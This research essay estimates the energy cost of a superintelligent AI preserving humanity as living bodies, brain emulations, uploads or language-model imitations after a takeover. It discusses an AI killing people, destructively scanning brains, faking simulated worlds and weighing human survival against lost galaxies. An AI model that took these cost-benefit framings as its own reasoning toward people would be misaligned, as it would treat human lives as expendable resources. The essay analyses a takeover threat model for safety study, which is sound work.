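The network ran up to 3,640 times faster than the detailed solver, and *NOBLE* (2025) reports a factor of 4,200 for an earlier, single-cell version. The energy saving is smaller because the network ran on a powerful graphics chip, while the solver computed its predictions one at a time. If the solver kept one processor core busy at 30 watts and the graphics chip drew 450 watts, the network used about 240 times less energy.

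Modellers can also keep some of the biological detail. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a neuron model with one ordinary compartment for the cell body and a small trained network in place of the dendrites. This model runs up to 10 times faster than the full version.

*Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models* (2026), a survey, warns that trained networks fail on inputs unlike their training data, and that training can take long enough to cancel the benefit. Training time hardly matters if an AI plans to run the result for a thousand years, but the failures do, because a brain running that long will produce some unfamiliar inputs.

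Small errors may also matter more inside a brain than in a test of one cell. If a neuron fires once a second and its replacement wrongly fires in 1% of the silent milliseconds, the replacement adds about ten false impulses a second. Nobody has connected billions of compressed neurons to find out whether such errors cancel or build up. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) describes networks with layers of about a thousand of Spieler's neurons, but these networks learn a task from scratch and don't copy any brain.

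Learning is another difficulty, because experience changes a real neuron's dendrites as well as its synapses. Beniaguev suggests that a compressed neuron could keep learning at its synapses while the rest of its network stayed fixed, but the fixed part would not reproduce the changes in the dendrites.

### Compressing a whole person

The same method might work on larger pieces, such as a column of cortex, a brain region, or the whole brain. *Replication Ethics* (2017) suggests that after some analysis and optimisation, an emulation might need far fewer logic gates or far less energy, though it gives no figure. The best available hint is Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second for matching the brain's abilities. It suggests that compute could fall by another factor of a thousand from the level of the compressed neurons, if a smaller network could hold everything that makes the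 person who they are.

To train such a network, an AI would first have to run the compute-intensive emulation and record it. Recording the neurons would yield far more data than recording behaviour. At the 7 bits a second per neuron that Levy and Calvert use, the cortex produces about 10^11 bits a second, whereas speech carries about 40. A network trained on speech and actions alone would have the same shortage of data as a language model trained on a diary.

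Long-term change would be hard to capture even with full recordings. A few hours of data might be enough to show how someone answers a question or catches a ball, but showing how their beliefs change after a bereavement takes months of simulated life, and probably many versions of those months. Running a 2.4-megawatt emulation for one year uses 7.6 × 10^13 joules, which adds 2,400 watts to the compressed person's average power over a thousand years, or 2.4 watts over a million years. An AI that planned far enough ahead could ignore this added power. A human might object to the recording itself, since the original emulation would have to go through whatever the training data has to cover.

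The more an AI compresses an emulated brain, the less the result shares the original's internal workings. At some point, the result is an imitation trained on a brain rather than an emulation of one.

### How well language models imitate people

Researchers have already tested imitations of particular people on thousands of subjects. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on topics from childhood to politics. They gave each transcript to a language model, told it to answer as that person, and compared its answers with the person's own. The table shows results from the November 2026 version of the study for the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire.

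| Source of the answers | Share matching the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with the same material, trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

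People don't always give the same answers when asked again, so researchers often divide a model's score by the retest score. By that measure, the model with both kinds of material scores 92%, but always choosing the most common answer scores 75% without any knowledge of the person. In raw scores, the most common answer is 20 points below the person's own retest. The model closes about two thirds of that gap, and the specially trained one closes nearly four fifths.

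In real-money games where participants decided how much to share or whether to trust a stranger, models given the interviews predicted people's choices no better than models given only basic facts. The models also behaved more like textbook rational actors than people do.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favorable result from 19 new studies of people who had already answered more than 500 questions. Each person's "digital twin", a language model given all those answers, was asked the same new questions as the person. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for models given only 14 demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the humans' at about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic models. The twins predicted slightly who would answer higher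 than whom, but otherwise mostly reproduced the answers of a type of person.

The two results are compatible. Park's questions covered politics, religion and family, which people discuss in interviews, while Peng's covered unfamiliar material such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods. Peng's correlation also compares different people on one question, which is a harder test than comparing one person's answers across many questions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern for personality scores, with most models predicting values near the average. Such predictions have a low error for most people but give little information about any individual.

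People who know someone can detect imitations that fool strangers. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), seven acquaintances of one person and five strangers tried to pick which of several replies that person had written. The strangers chose the best imitations at least as often as the real replies, while the acquaintances chose the real replies most often. The panel had only twelve people, but the result fits the larger studies. *Who are you?* (2026) proposes a fairer test, in which the machine and the person's friends compete to impersonate that person.

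In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) distinguishes resembling a particular person from resembling humans in general. Brunet argues that a short conversation with a stranger is an easy test to pass, and that the hardest thing to copy is how events change a person over the years. Today's imitations are poor substitutes if an AI wants to preserve the people now alive. If it only wants something that talks like a human, they may already be good enough, and it doesn't matter that they don't match anyone in particular.

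### The power an imitation needs

A language model performs about two operations for every parameter it uses to produce a token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that uses 10^11 parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. At five tokens a second, a little faster than ordinary speech, it needs about 10^12 operations per second.

Doing this on an AI server would take about 10 watts, including cooling, if the server ran at 10% of its peak speed. At 40% it would take only 2.4 watts, but 10% is more realistic for generating text because the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory.

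Google's measurements give a similar figure. The company reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, or about 860 joules, including cooling and idle machines. Google did not give the length of a typical answer, but a 300-token answer would take about 3 joules per token, or 14 watts at five tokens a second.

Language-model imitations are the only substitutes running today that use less power than a human body, about one-seventh as much. Their average power could be lower still, because an imitation doesn't need to compute anything while it is silent. People speak roughly 16,000 words a day, and an imitation that produced only those words would average about 0.7 watts at 3 joules per token.

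The power needed could also be much higher. Models that reason at length before answering produce many tokens that nobody reads, and an imitation that watched its surroundings and kept up a stream of thought might need 50 tokens a second. That would take 140 watts, more than the person's body uses. A long memory increases the power needed, because the model has to process whatever it retrieves.

Model size doesn't seem to limit accuracy. The most accurate model in Park and colleagues' table has 27 billion parameters, about a quarter of the 10^11 assumed here. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop or a single graphics chip and correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in 84% of cases. Answering surveys is a small part of being a person, but on ordinary chips at their physical limit, even the 10^11-parameter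 model would need only a few hundredths of a watt at 10% of peak speed. An AI could therefore make its imitations a thousand times more elaborate and still use less power than a human body.

### A simulated body and somewhere to live

An emulated brain needs something to see and touch. Simulating the mechanics of a body takes little computation. In 2012, Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa reported that MuJoCo, a program for simulating robots, could calculate the motion of a simple humanoid about 400,000 times a second on a 12-core computer. A thousand updates a second is plenty for smooth movement, so that computer could animate 400 bodies in real time, for less than a watt each. Hunger, hormones and heartbeat would add little computation because they change slowly.

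A PlayStation 5 performs about 10^13 operations per second and draws about 200 watts while it renders a detailed world for one player. Rendering scenery for an emulation could take less power, since the eye sees sharply only in a small central patch and the program could blur the rest. Even at 200 watts, scenery would add less than 0.01% to the power used by a 2.4-megawatt emulation. With a 10-watt imitation, scenery would use most of the total power, though an imitation that communicates only in words needs no scenery.

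Video games save computation by leaving out whatever the player can't see. *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Nick Bostrom, 2003) applies the same idea to whole worlds, as part of an argument that advanced civilisations could run enormous numbers of simulated people. A simulator could omit the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail only when someone used a microscope. Bostrom estimates that the human senses take in at most about 10^8 bits a second, and concludes that simulating this input would take very little computation compared with simulating the brain.

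The astrophysicist Franco Vazza reached a very different answer in 2025, in a paper on whether our own universe could be a simulation. The calculation for the Earth goes roughly like this:

1. Physics limits how much information a sphere of a given size and energy can hold. For the Earth, the limit is about 10^75 bits.
2. At 2.7 kelvins, the temperature of deep space, Landauer's limit is about 2.6 × 10^-23 joules per bit.
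3. Encoding the Earth therefore takes more than 10^52 joules.

That is about 200 million times the energy the Sun will emit in its lifetime, and it is needed before the simulation's first step.

Bostrom and Vazza estimate the requirements of different simulations. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms, so 10^75 bits allows about 10^25 bits per atom, far more than an ordinary description of an atom contains. Recording the whole planet once at a thousand bits per atom would take about two and a half hours of the Sun's output. Nearly all of those atoms are underground, where nobody will ever look. The senses of 8 billion people together take in at most about 10^18 bits a second. Generating PlayStation-quality scenery for each of those people would draw less than a megawatt in total on hardware that did 10^17 operations per joule.

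Vazza also considers a coarser simulation of Earth, with just enough detail to match observations of high-energy neutrinos, and still finds the requirement astronomically large. This is a reasonable test of whether we live in a simulation, because we have neutrino detectors. But an AI that houses humans only because of a weak preference to do so could leave out the detectors, fake their readings, or tell everyone that the world is simulated, so Bostrom's figures are a better guide to the resources it would need.

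Simplified surroundings leave out nearly everything that makes the living Earth worth the 20 megawatts of sunlight it receives per person. A forest would have no insects until someone turned over a log, and wild animals would exist only while someone was watching. Scientists would learn only what the programmers had put in.

Other people are the part of anyone's surroundings that takes the most computing to simulate. If every neighbour has to be an emulation, placing one person in a village of a hundred requires a hundred emulations. Bostrom discusses "shadow-people", who would have just enough detail that the fully simulated people noticed nothing odd, and says it is unclear how much less computing they would need. Judging by language models, strangers who only have short conversations would use perhaps 10 watts each, though a spouse would be harder to imitate.

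### Running people slowly

Hanson imagines retired emulations living on at slow speeds because they can't afford faster ones. If power use is proportional to speed, slowing an emulation down spreads its energy use over more calendar time but, to a first approximation, doesn't change the energy needed for a year of experience. The table shows this for a moderately detailed emulation that draws 2.4 megawatts at normal speed.

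| Speed | Power | Calendar time for a year of experience | Energy for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.4 MW | 1 year | 7.6 × 10^13 J |
| A thousandth | 2.4 kW | 1,000 years | 7.6 × 10^13 J |
| 1/24,000 | 100 W | 24,000 years | 7.6 × 10^13 J |

At 1/24,000 of normal speed, the emulation draws as much power as a living body, but it takes 24,000 years to experience one year. A living person uses 3.2 × 10^9 joules for a year of experience, and the emulation uses 24,000 times as much.

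Whether slowing counts as a saving therefore depends on what the AI wants. It can keep humans in existence at every date on almost as little power as it likes, but slowing saves nothing if the AI wants a given amount of human life to be lived. The slowed people would be very easy to guard and would notice no difference as long as their surroundings slowed down with them, but they could no longer hold a conversation with anyone outside.

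Running an emulated person for only one day a year cuts average power 365-fold but, like slower running, doesn't change the energy used per year of experience. The person can talk to others at normal speed on that day. Biological people can't be paused this way, because they have to eat every day and nobody has revived a frozen person.

Slowing an emulation down doesn't always reduce its power use in proportion. Holding 170 trillion synapses in the fast memory of today's AI chips takes around 1.4 megawatts at any speed. Many emulated people could share that memory by taking turns on one machine, with the others kept on solid-state drives, which use less power. A solid-state drive uses a joule or two to move a gigabyte, so swapping one person's 2.7 petabytes out and another's in would take about 10 megajoules, as much energy as running the emulation for four seconds. If each turn lasted an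 hour, swapping would add about 0.1% to the energy used.

Slowing the chips themselves can save energy, because they can then run at a lower voltage. Reversible computers would save the most. At a thousandth of the speed, they would use a thousandth of the energy for each year of experience, until leakage and other fixed losses took over. However, they would also need more hardware time, since each person would occupy a machine for a thousand years to experience one year.

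### Not running them at all

A stored scan needs the least power of these options, but not always a negligible amount. Today's 30-terabyte hard disks each draw about 7 watts to keep spinning. Storing the 2.7 petabytes needed for one person's synapses would take 90 of them, which would draw about 630 watts, six times as much as a living person uses.

Magnetic tape needs no power on the shelf. One person would fit on 150 cartridges of 18 terabytes each, which an archivist would have to copy to fresh tape every 20 years or so. A pair of tape drives, each drawing 30 watts, would take about 80 days to make the copy at 400 megabytes a second and would use 400 million joules. That averages about 0.6 watts over 20 years, or a little over one watt with a spare copy. Keeping the room cool and dry would use some additional power.

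DNA is far more compact. In 2017, Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored files in synthetic DNA at a density of 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, storing one person would take 13 milligrams of DNA, and storing the 8 billion people now alive would take about 100 tonnes. Dried and kept cold, DNA can last for thousands of years. In a naturally cold place, it would need almost no power except to make an occasional fresh copy.

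An AI might be able to store much less than the full synapse record. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist of the Landauer limit) estimated in 1986, from experiments on how fast people learn and forget, that an adult retains about a billion bits of memory. That is 125 megabytes, one part in 20 million of the full record. Nobody knows how to extract those bits from a brain, or how much of a person they would leave out.

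## The one-time costs of scanning a brain and of raising a person

Upkeep leaves out the energy it takes to bring a person or a substitute into being. To include it, divide that one-time energy by the number of copies and years that share it, then add the upkeep:

average power per person = one-time energy ÷ (number of copies × seconds of running) + upkeep

Suppose making an upload takes 10^15 joules and running each copy takes 10 watts. A single copy that runs for a thousand years averages about 32 kilowatts, nearly all of it from making the upload. If that initial energy is spread over a million copies that run equally long, each averages 10.03 watts.

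### Preserving, cutting and imaging a brain

Nobody has scanned a whole human brain in enough detail to trace its wiring. In 2024, Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the largest such scan of human tissue so far, which covered about one cubic millimetre that surgeons had removed from an epilepsy patient. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times as large.

Before scanning a brain, technicians pump chemicals through its blood vessels to preserve the tissue, then remove the brain and cut it up. Every method that can show single synapses destroys the brain, so an AI could not upload people this way without killing them.

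The established method is to cut the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. Zanichelli and colleagues report that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. Assuming each draws 10 kilowatts, including its pumps and cooling, they would use about 10^17 joules over the decade.

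Expansion microscopy uses a gel that swells as it absorbs water, stretching the brain tissue with it until an ordinary light microscope can make out the synapses. Expanding a human brain 16-fold in each direction would produce about five cubic metres of gel. Antibodies can also mark particular proteins in the expanded tissue, which helps identify each synapse's type, something electron microscopes mostly do not show.

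The 2025 method LICONN used tissue expansion to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would take 900,000 years to image a human brain. Another system, ExA-SPIM, records about 56 times as many voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second, but too coarsely to trace dense wiring. If engineers could combine ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's detail, 16,000 microscopes could image the brain in a year. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, the microscopes would cost up to $4 billion. Preparing 1.2 million blocks of tissue, at about an hour and a half of handling per block, would also occupy a thousand people full-time for a year. If each microscope drew 2 kilowatts, again an assumption, the imaging would use about 10^15 joules.

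The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), compared with about 16 zettabytes of digital storage in the whole world in 2025. Compression can shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a human wiring diagram to need between 1 petabyte and 100 exabytes, depending on compression. The low end allows only about six bytes per synapse, so it could hold a finished diagram but none of the images used to make it.

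### Tracing the wires

Software then has to follow every fibre from image to image. A fibre one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them may cut it in two or join it to a neighbour. Correcting these mistakes by hand has been the most expensive part of the work.

The first worm wiring diagram, from 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. But mammal neurons are harder to map. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that checking one mouse cortical neuron takes about 40 hours, or $400 at outsourced wages. At that rate, the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would take 640 billion hours, or 80 hours for every person alive.

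The newest tools make checking much faster. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, proposes ways to join neuron fragments and rejects results that don't look like real neurons. It raised checking speed 84-fold on high-quality images. Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, so a human brain would still take about 18 billion hours.

The research organisation E11 Bio makes neurons easier to tell apart. Viruses carry genes for 18 marker proteins into the tissue, and each cell makes its own combination, which works as a barcode. In a test on mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with single-colour methods. The barcode also lets software recognise a neuron on the far side of a damaged patch. But only living cells can make the proteins, so an AI would have to treat people before killing them, and the best injected viruses reach just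 5 to 20% of brain cells.

Cost estimates have fallen quickly as a result. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected hand-checking a mouse brain to cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole mouse diagram could be made for $100 million. Extrapolating to humans, and assuming that software takes over nearly all the checking, he estimates about $100 billion for the first diagram and tens of billions for each later one, since the microscopes would already be paid for. The summary of the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which also comes to roughly $100 billion for a human brain. For a human diagram to cost $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

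For an AI, joules matter more than dollars. If the tracing software does a million operations for each of 1.2 × 10^21 voxels, it uses about 1.2 × 10^15 joules at 10^12 operations per joule. The faster light microscopes bring the total to roughly 2 × 10^15 joules per brain. An estimate based on money is much higher, because the world economy uses about 6 million joules per dollar of output, so a $30 billion scan corresponds to nearly 2 × 10^17 joules. That estimate includes building the equipment and supporting the workers, so the lower one is closer to what an AI would use once it had the machines.

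Better physics could lower both figures. The lower one works out to almost 2 millionths of a joule per voxel. At a billionth of a joule per voxel, scanning a whole brain would take about a trillion joules.

### Fitting the model

Modellers fill in what the wiring diagram leaves out, such as the strength of each connection, by adjusting the model's settings until its activity matches recordings of real neurons. Recordings alone can't determine the right settings, because many different combinations produce the same activity. In animals, experimenters can narrow down the combinations by switching chosen neurons on and off with light.

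Nothing like this is possible across a living human brain. Surgeons have recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once with a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes. An AI would therefore have to work out each neuron's behaviour from its shape and proteins, using rules learned from other neurons. It could learn these rules by growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and preserving them to see what had changed. Nobody knows how many such measurements it would need, but a million might cost around $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

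Simulating the molecules instead might take 10^22 to 10^24 operations per measurement. A million such simulations would use 10^16 to 10^18 joules on 2026 hardware, more than the scan itself. But most of the rules are probably common to everyone, so the AI would need to run the simulations only once. Shared among 8 billion people, even 10^18 joules is about 125 million joules each, or two weeks of food energy.

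Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because the data will come from many individuals. A generic emulation avoids the hardest part of the fitting, and an AI that just wanted some humans to exist might make only generic ones.

### Raising a child

A 100-watt body uses 17.5 megawatt-hours (6.3 × 10^10 joules) in twenty years. This is an upper estimate of the food energy needed to raise a person to age twenty, since small children eat less than adults. Pregnancy adds about 0.1 megawatt-hours.

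The rest of an upbringing takes more energy than the food. Twenty years at 600 watts, enough for a decent life, food included, if energy is used efficiently, comes to 105 megawatt-hours. The total is about 440 megawatt-hours at the world's average energy use and about 1,600 at the American average. At 2 × 10^15 joules, scanning one brain would still take as much energy as 1,200 upbringings at the world average, or the food for 32,000 childhoods.

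People also die, so an AI that maintained a biological population would have to keep raising children to replace them. But the 100-watt average already includes children, so adding 17.5 megawatt-hours for every birth would count their food twice.

### The comparison with training an AI

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar comparison when asked about AI's electricity use in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he replied, citing twenty years of life and food and the evolution and learning of the 100 billion people who came before. Futurism reports that he called it "unfair" to compare training a model with a person answering one question.

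Altman prefers to compare the energy a trained model and a grown person use to answer the same question, and he thinks AI has probably already caught up by that measure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, cites Altman's 2025 figure of 0.34 watt-hours per ChatGPT query. A human body uses that much energy in about 12 seconds, so Altman is right about any question that takes a person longer than that, if the figure still holds. It predates GPT-5, and harder tasks use more energy. The comparison also excludes the energy a person uses during the rest of the day, when the model can sit idle.

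Many of the replies objected to the comparison on grounds of dignity. eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls AI Water Usage Claims ‘Totally Insane’* quotes Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, who does not want a world that would "equate a piece of technology to a human". Other critics called the comparison dehumanising. This is a fair complaint about how people should treat one another, but it doesn't change the calculation.

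The arithmetic also counts different things on each side. If 100 billion ancestors each lived thirty years on 100 watts, they used about 10^22 joules, or 330 megawatt-hours for each person now alive. But language models learn from what those ancestors and their descendants wrote, so the comparison should include that energy on both sides or on neither. The electricity figure for a training run also omits the energy used to make the chips and run the failed experiments.

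If ancestors are not counted, training a large model takes far more energy than raising a person. A training run of 10^26 operations would use about 67,000 megawatt-hours on an AI server at 40% of its peak speed. That equals the food energy for 3,800 childhoods, or the total energy used in about 150 upbringings at the world average. The comparison is similar for carbon. An audit reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog gives 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training Mistral Large 2 and using it for 18 months. At the world average of about 6.5 tonnes per person a year, 160 people would produce roughly as much in twenty years.

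One trained model can serve millions of users at once, while each child has to grow up separately. Divided among a million running copies, the 67,000 megawatt-hours comes to 67 kilowatt-hours each, or four weeks of food energy for one person.

### Three ways to replace humanity

An AI could upload everyone, upload one person and copy the file, or make simplified people without scanning anyone, who would be imitations. The table applies the formula to 8 billion people under each plan, leaving out upkeep and the work of fitting general rules. It assumes 2 × 10^15 joules per scan and a single training run of 10^26 operations for the simplified people.

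| Plan | Total one-time energy (joules) | Share per person (joules) | Added power over 1,000 years | Added power over a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan all 8 billion | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^15 | 63 kW | 63 W |
| Scan one, make 8 billion copies | 4 × 10^16 | 5 million | 0.0002 W | Under a millionth of a watt |
| Make imitations without a scan | 2.4 × 10^14 | 30,000 | A millionth of a watt | A billionth of a watt |

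Scanning everyone would use as much energy as humanity now uses in 25,000 years. That is a great deal of energy for an AI confined to the Earth, but the Sun gives off as much in about a twentieth of a second.

Uploading everyone could still be a poor way to save energy. If an upload ran on 10 watts and the original person had lived on 100, the 90 watts saved would take about 700,000 years to offset the energy used by the scan. If the scan used a trillion joules, it would take 350 years. An upload that needed megawatts, as it would on today's hardware, would never offset the scan because it would use more power than the person did.

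If many copies are made from one scan, the scan adds very little to the energy used per person. Each person then takes 5 million joules, about 14 hours of food energy, and most of that goes to writing 2.7 petabytes of synapse data to storage. For more variety, an AI could scan a thousand people and make 8 million copies of each, which would add about 0.008 watts per person when averaged over a thousand years. Almost everyone now alive would still die without being uploaded.

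Imitations need the fewest resources up front because they require neither a scan nor petabytes of synapse data. Even if each imitation needed its own training run, that run would use about an eighth as much energy as a scan.

Emulations also need computers, which wear out. If making an AI chip takes 1.5 billion joules and an emulation needs 9,400 chips to hold its synapses, replacing them every five years adds an average of about 90 kilowatts to the emulation's power use. Making more copies doesn't reduce this figure per copy, because each running copy needs its own share of a machine.

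People who are already alive need no scan, training run or new childhood. Their parents, teachers and farmers have already spent that energy, so an AI that killed them would save only what they would have used from then on. If it wrecked the planet's surface and moved them into shelters, it would have to spend energy on construction. At 10 million joules per kilogram, making the 43 tonnes of buildings, vehicles and industry needed for a decent life would take about 4 × 10^11 joules per person, less than 1/4,000 of the energy for a scan.

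## How large the gap is, and when it would decide an AI's choice

An imitation of a person already uses about a tenth as much power as a living body. A moderately detailed emulation on today's hardware would use about 24,000 times as much power as a body, but on computers close to the physical limit it might use only a tenth as much as a body. Even a large energy saving would not always decide an AI's choice, because the energy involved is a tiny fraction of a star's output.

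### The ratios

Each ratio in the table is the power a biological human needs divided by the power a substitute needs, so a ratio above 1 means the substitute uses less. The table uses three figures for the biological human: 100 watts for a body, about 2 kilowatts for a comfortable life (a little under today's world average), and about 20 megawatts for each person's share of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

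The figures for today's hardware assume a good AI server and efficient software. Even so, the crude emulation draws 1.4 megawatts, because storing its synapses takes thousands of chips that mostly sit idle. The figures near the physical limit assume a computer that performs 10^17 operations per joule and still erases a few thousand bits per operation.

| Substitute (operations per second) | Power | Ratio to a body (100 W) | Ratio to a comfortable life (2 kW) | Ratio to a share of sunlight (20 MW) |
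|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (10^12), today | 10 W | 10 | 200 | 2 million |
| Crude emulation (10^15), today | 1.4 MW | 1/14,000 | 1/700 | 14 |
| Moderately detailed emulation (10^18), today | 2.4 MW | 1/24,000 | 1/1,200 | 8 |
| Detailed electrophysiology (10^22), today | 24 GW | 1/240 million | 1/12 million | 1/1,200 |
| Imitation, near the limit | 0.00001 W | 10 million | 200 million | 2 trillion |
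| Crude emulation, near the limit | 0.01 W | 10,000 | 200,000 | 2 billion |
| Moderately detailed emulation, near the limit | 10 W | 10 | 200 | 2 million |
| Detailed electrophysiology, near the limit | 100 kW | 1/1,000 | 1/50 | 200 |

Today, the imitation is the only substitute that uses less power than a human body alone, and only if it lives in a world of text. Scenery like a video game's would add about 200 watts and cancel the saving. Near the limit, the two simpler emulations also use less power than a body, but the most detailed one still uses a thousand times as much as the person it copies.

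Two of today's three emulations use less power than one person's share of the sunlight that sustains life on Earth. That result depends on efficient software. At the efficiency of CerebroSim, the largest published brain simulation, a moderately detailed emulation would draw 1.2 gigawatts, and the ratio of one person's share of sunlight to the emulation's power use would fall from 8 to 1/60.

Near the limit, the comparison with a comfortable life probably overstates the substitutes' advantage, because an AI with such good computers would presumably have better houses, farms and factories as well. If it could provide the same life on 500 watts, the ratio for a moderately detailed emulation would fall from 200 to 50. The 100 watts for a body could fall much less, since an adult brain alone needs 16 to 20 watts.

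### Where the saving turns into a loss

A substitute and a person draw the same power when:

operations per second = the person's power in watts × operations per joule

The table gives the break-even number of operations per second for four levels of hardware. A program that needs more than that number uses more power than the person. The figures are based on the efficiency the program actually achieves and include cooling where the estimate covers it.

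| Hardware | Operations per joule | Break-even with a body | Break-even with a comfortable life | Break-even with a share of sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As efficient as CerebroSim | 8 × 10^8 | 8 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^16 |
| AI server at 40% of peak | 4 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^18 |
| Ordinary chips at their limit | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^21 |
| Near the physical limit | 10^17 | 10^19 | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^24 |

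Even at their limit, then, ordinary chips could not run a moderately detailed emulation on as little power as a body.

The level of detail affects the result most. Detailed electrophysiology takes ten orders of magnitude more operations than an imitation, and adding small-molecule chemistry raises the difference to thirteen. Hardware efficiency varies by about eight orders of magnitude, from CerebroSim's to the physical limit. The choice of biological baseline changes the result by a little over five orders of magnitude, and making people smaller changes it by less than one.

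Detail is also a different kind of unknown from hardware, because the detail an emulation needs depends partly on neuroscience and partly on what the AI would accept as a human. Physics limits what hardware can do with a joule, whatever the AI wants. An AI content with a program that talks like a person could already save energy. An AI that insisted on simulating every ion channel would use more energy by uploading people, unless it could build a reversible computer. By the earlier estimate, a very slow reversible computer might run detailed electrophysiology on under 4 watts, which would raise the ratio in the table from 1/1,000 to more than 25.

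### Shares of the Sun's output

For an AI that collected all of the Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts, supporting 8 billion people in various forms would take these shares:

| What the AI powers for 8 billion people | Total power | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Imitations, near the physical limit | 80 kW | 2 × 10^-22 |
| Moderately detailed emulations, near the limit | 80 GW | 2 × 10^-16 |
| Living bodies | 800 GW | 2 × 10^-15 |
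| Comfortable lives | 16 TW | 4 × 10^-14 |
| Detailed electrophysiology, near the limit | 800 TW | 2 × 10^-12 |
| Moderately detailed emulations on today's hardware | 19,000 TW | 5 × 10^-11 |
| All the sunlight the Earth receives | 170,000 TW | 5 × 10^-10 |

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky converts the last row into money. If the Sun's output were worth $170 billion, the fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault, the sunlight reaching Earth would be worth $77. On the same scale, the food energy for every human body would be worth about 1/28 of a cent. Replacing the bodies with 10-watt emulations would save nine tenths of that.

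The 800 gigawatts would matter more to an AI still confined to Earth, since that is about 4% of the energy humanity uses. But such an AI would probably have hardware not much better than today's, and running 8 billion moderately detailed emulations on it would take about a thousand times humanity's energy supply. By the time an AI could save energy by uploading people, it might well have so much that the saving would hardly matter.

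A calculation based on matter gives a figure that at first looks more alarming. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes estimates that a computer could achieve 10^35 operations per second per kilogram. Assuming that a minimally comfortable person needs a hundred times their own weight in matter, or 8 tonnes, the commenter calculates that each second of one human life deprives an AI of about 10^39 operations. All existing computers would take 3 billion years to do that many, and the commenter concludes that the idea of biological humans surviving a takeover goes "straight out of window".

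The calculation leaves out power. Even if each operation erased only one bit, an 8-tonne computer of that density running at room temperature would need more than ten times all the sunlight the Earth receives. The Sun's entire output could power fewer than 200 million of them. An AI using such computers would therefore run out of energy long before it ran out of matter, and could leave 8 tonnes to each of 8 billion people without losing any computing. Those shares would total about 10^-11 of the Earth's mass. Reversible computers would make matter scarcer, because the same power could run many more of them.

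### What a delay costs

In his September 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that preserving the Earth would take under a billionth of an AI's long-run resources, and that uploads would take perhaps a trillionth. These guesses mostly reflect the galaxies an AI would lose by slowing its industrial expansion while it took care of people, and have little to do with power consumption.

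In a comment on *The title is reasonable*, a 2025 post by the LessWrong user Raemon, Greenblatt estimates that each year of delay loses about a third of a billionth of all reachable resources.

A rough calculation supports this. The reachable region is a sphere about 16.5 billion light-years in radius. A year's wait brings its edge about one light-year closer, and the volume of a sphere shrinks three times as fast, in percentage terms, as its radius:

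3 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10 per year

That is about half of Greenblatt's figure, which is close enough for this purpose. The region contains about 20 billion galaxies, so a year's delay would lose the AI four to seven of them.

Greenblatt's rate converts any share of resources into an amount of time. For each share, the table shows what he thinks an AI could do for people in that time.

| Share of long-run resources | Delay it pays for | What the AI could do for people |
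|---|---|---|
| 10^-12 | About a day | Keep them as uploads, by his rough guess |
| 3 × 10^-11 | A month | Probably get everyone into shelters |
| 3 × 10^-10 | A year | Probably avoid wrecking the Earth |
| 10^-9 | Three years | Avoid wrecking the Earth, even at the top of his range |

The gap measured in delay differs from the gap measured in watts, because the delay happens once and hardly depends on how much power a person uses. The AI has to pause anything that would kill people, such as boiling the oceans, until they are somewhere safe. Collecting a person who needs 100 watts takes about as long as collecting one who will need 10.

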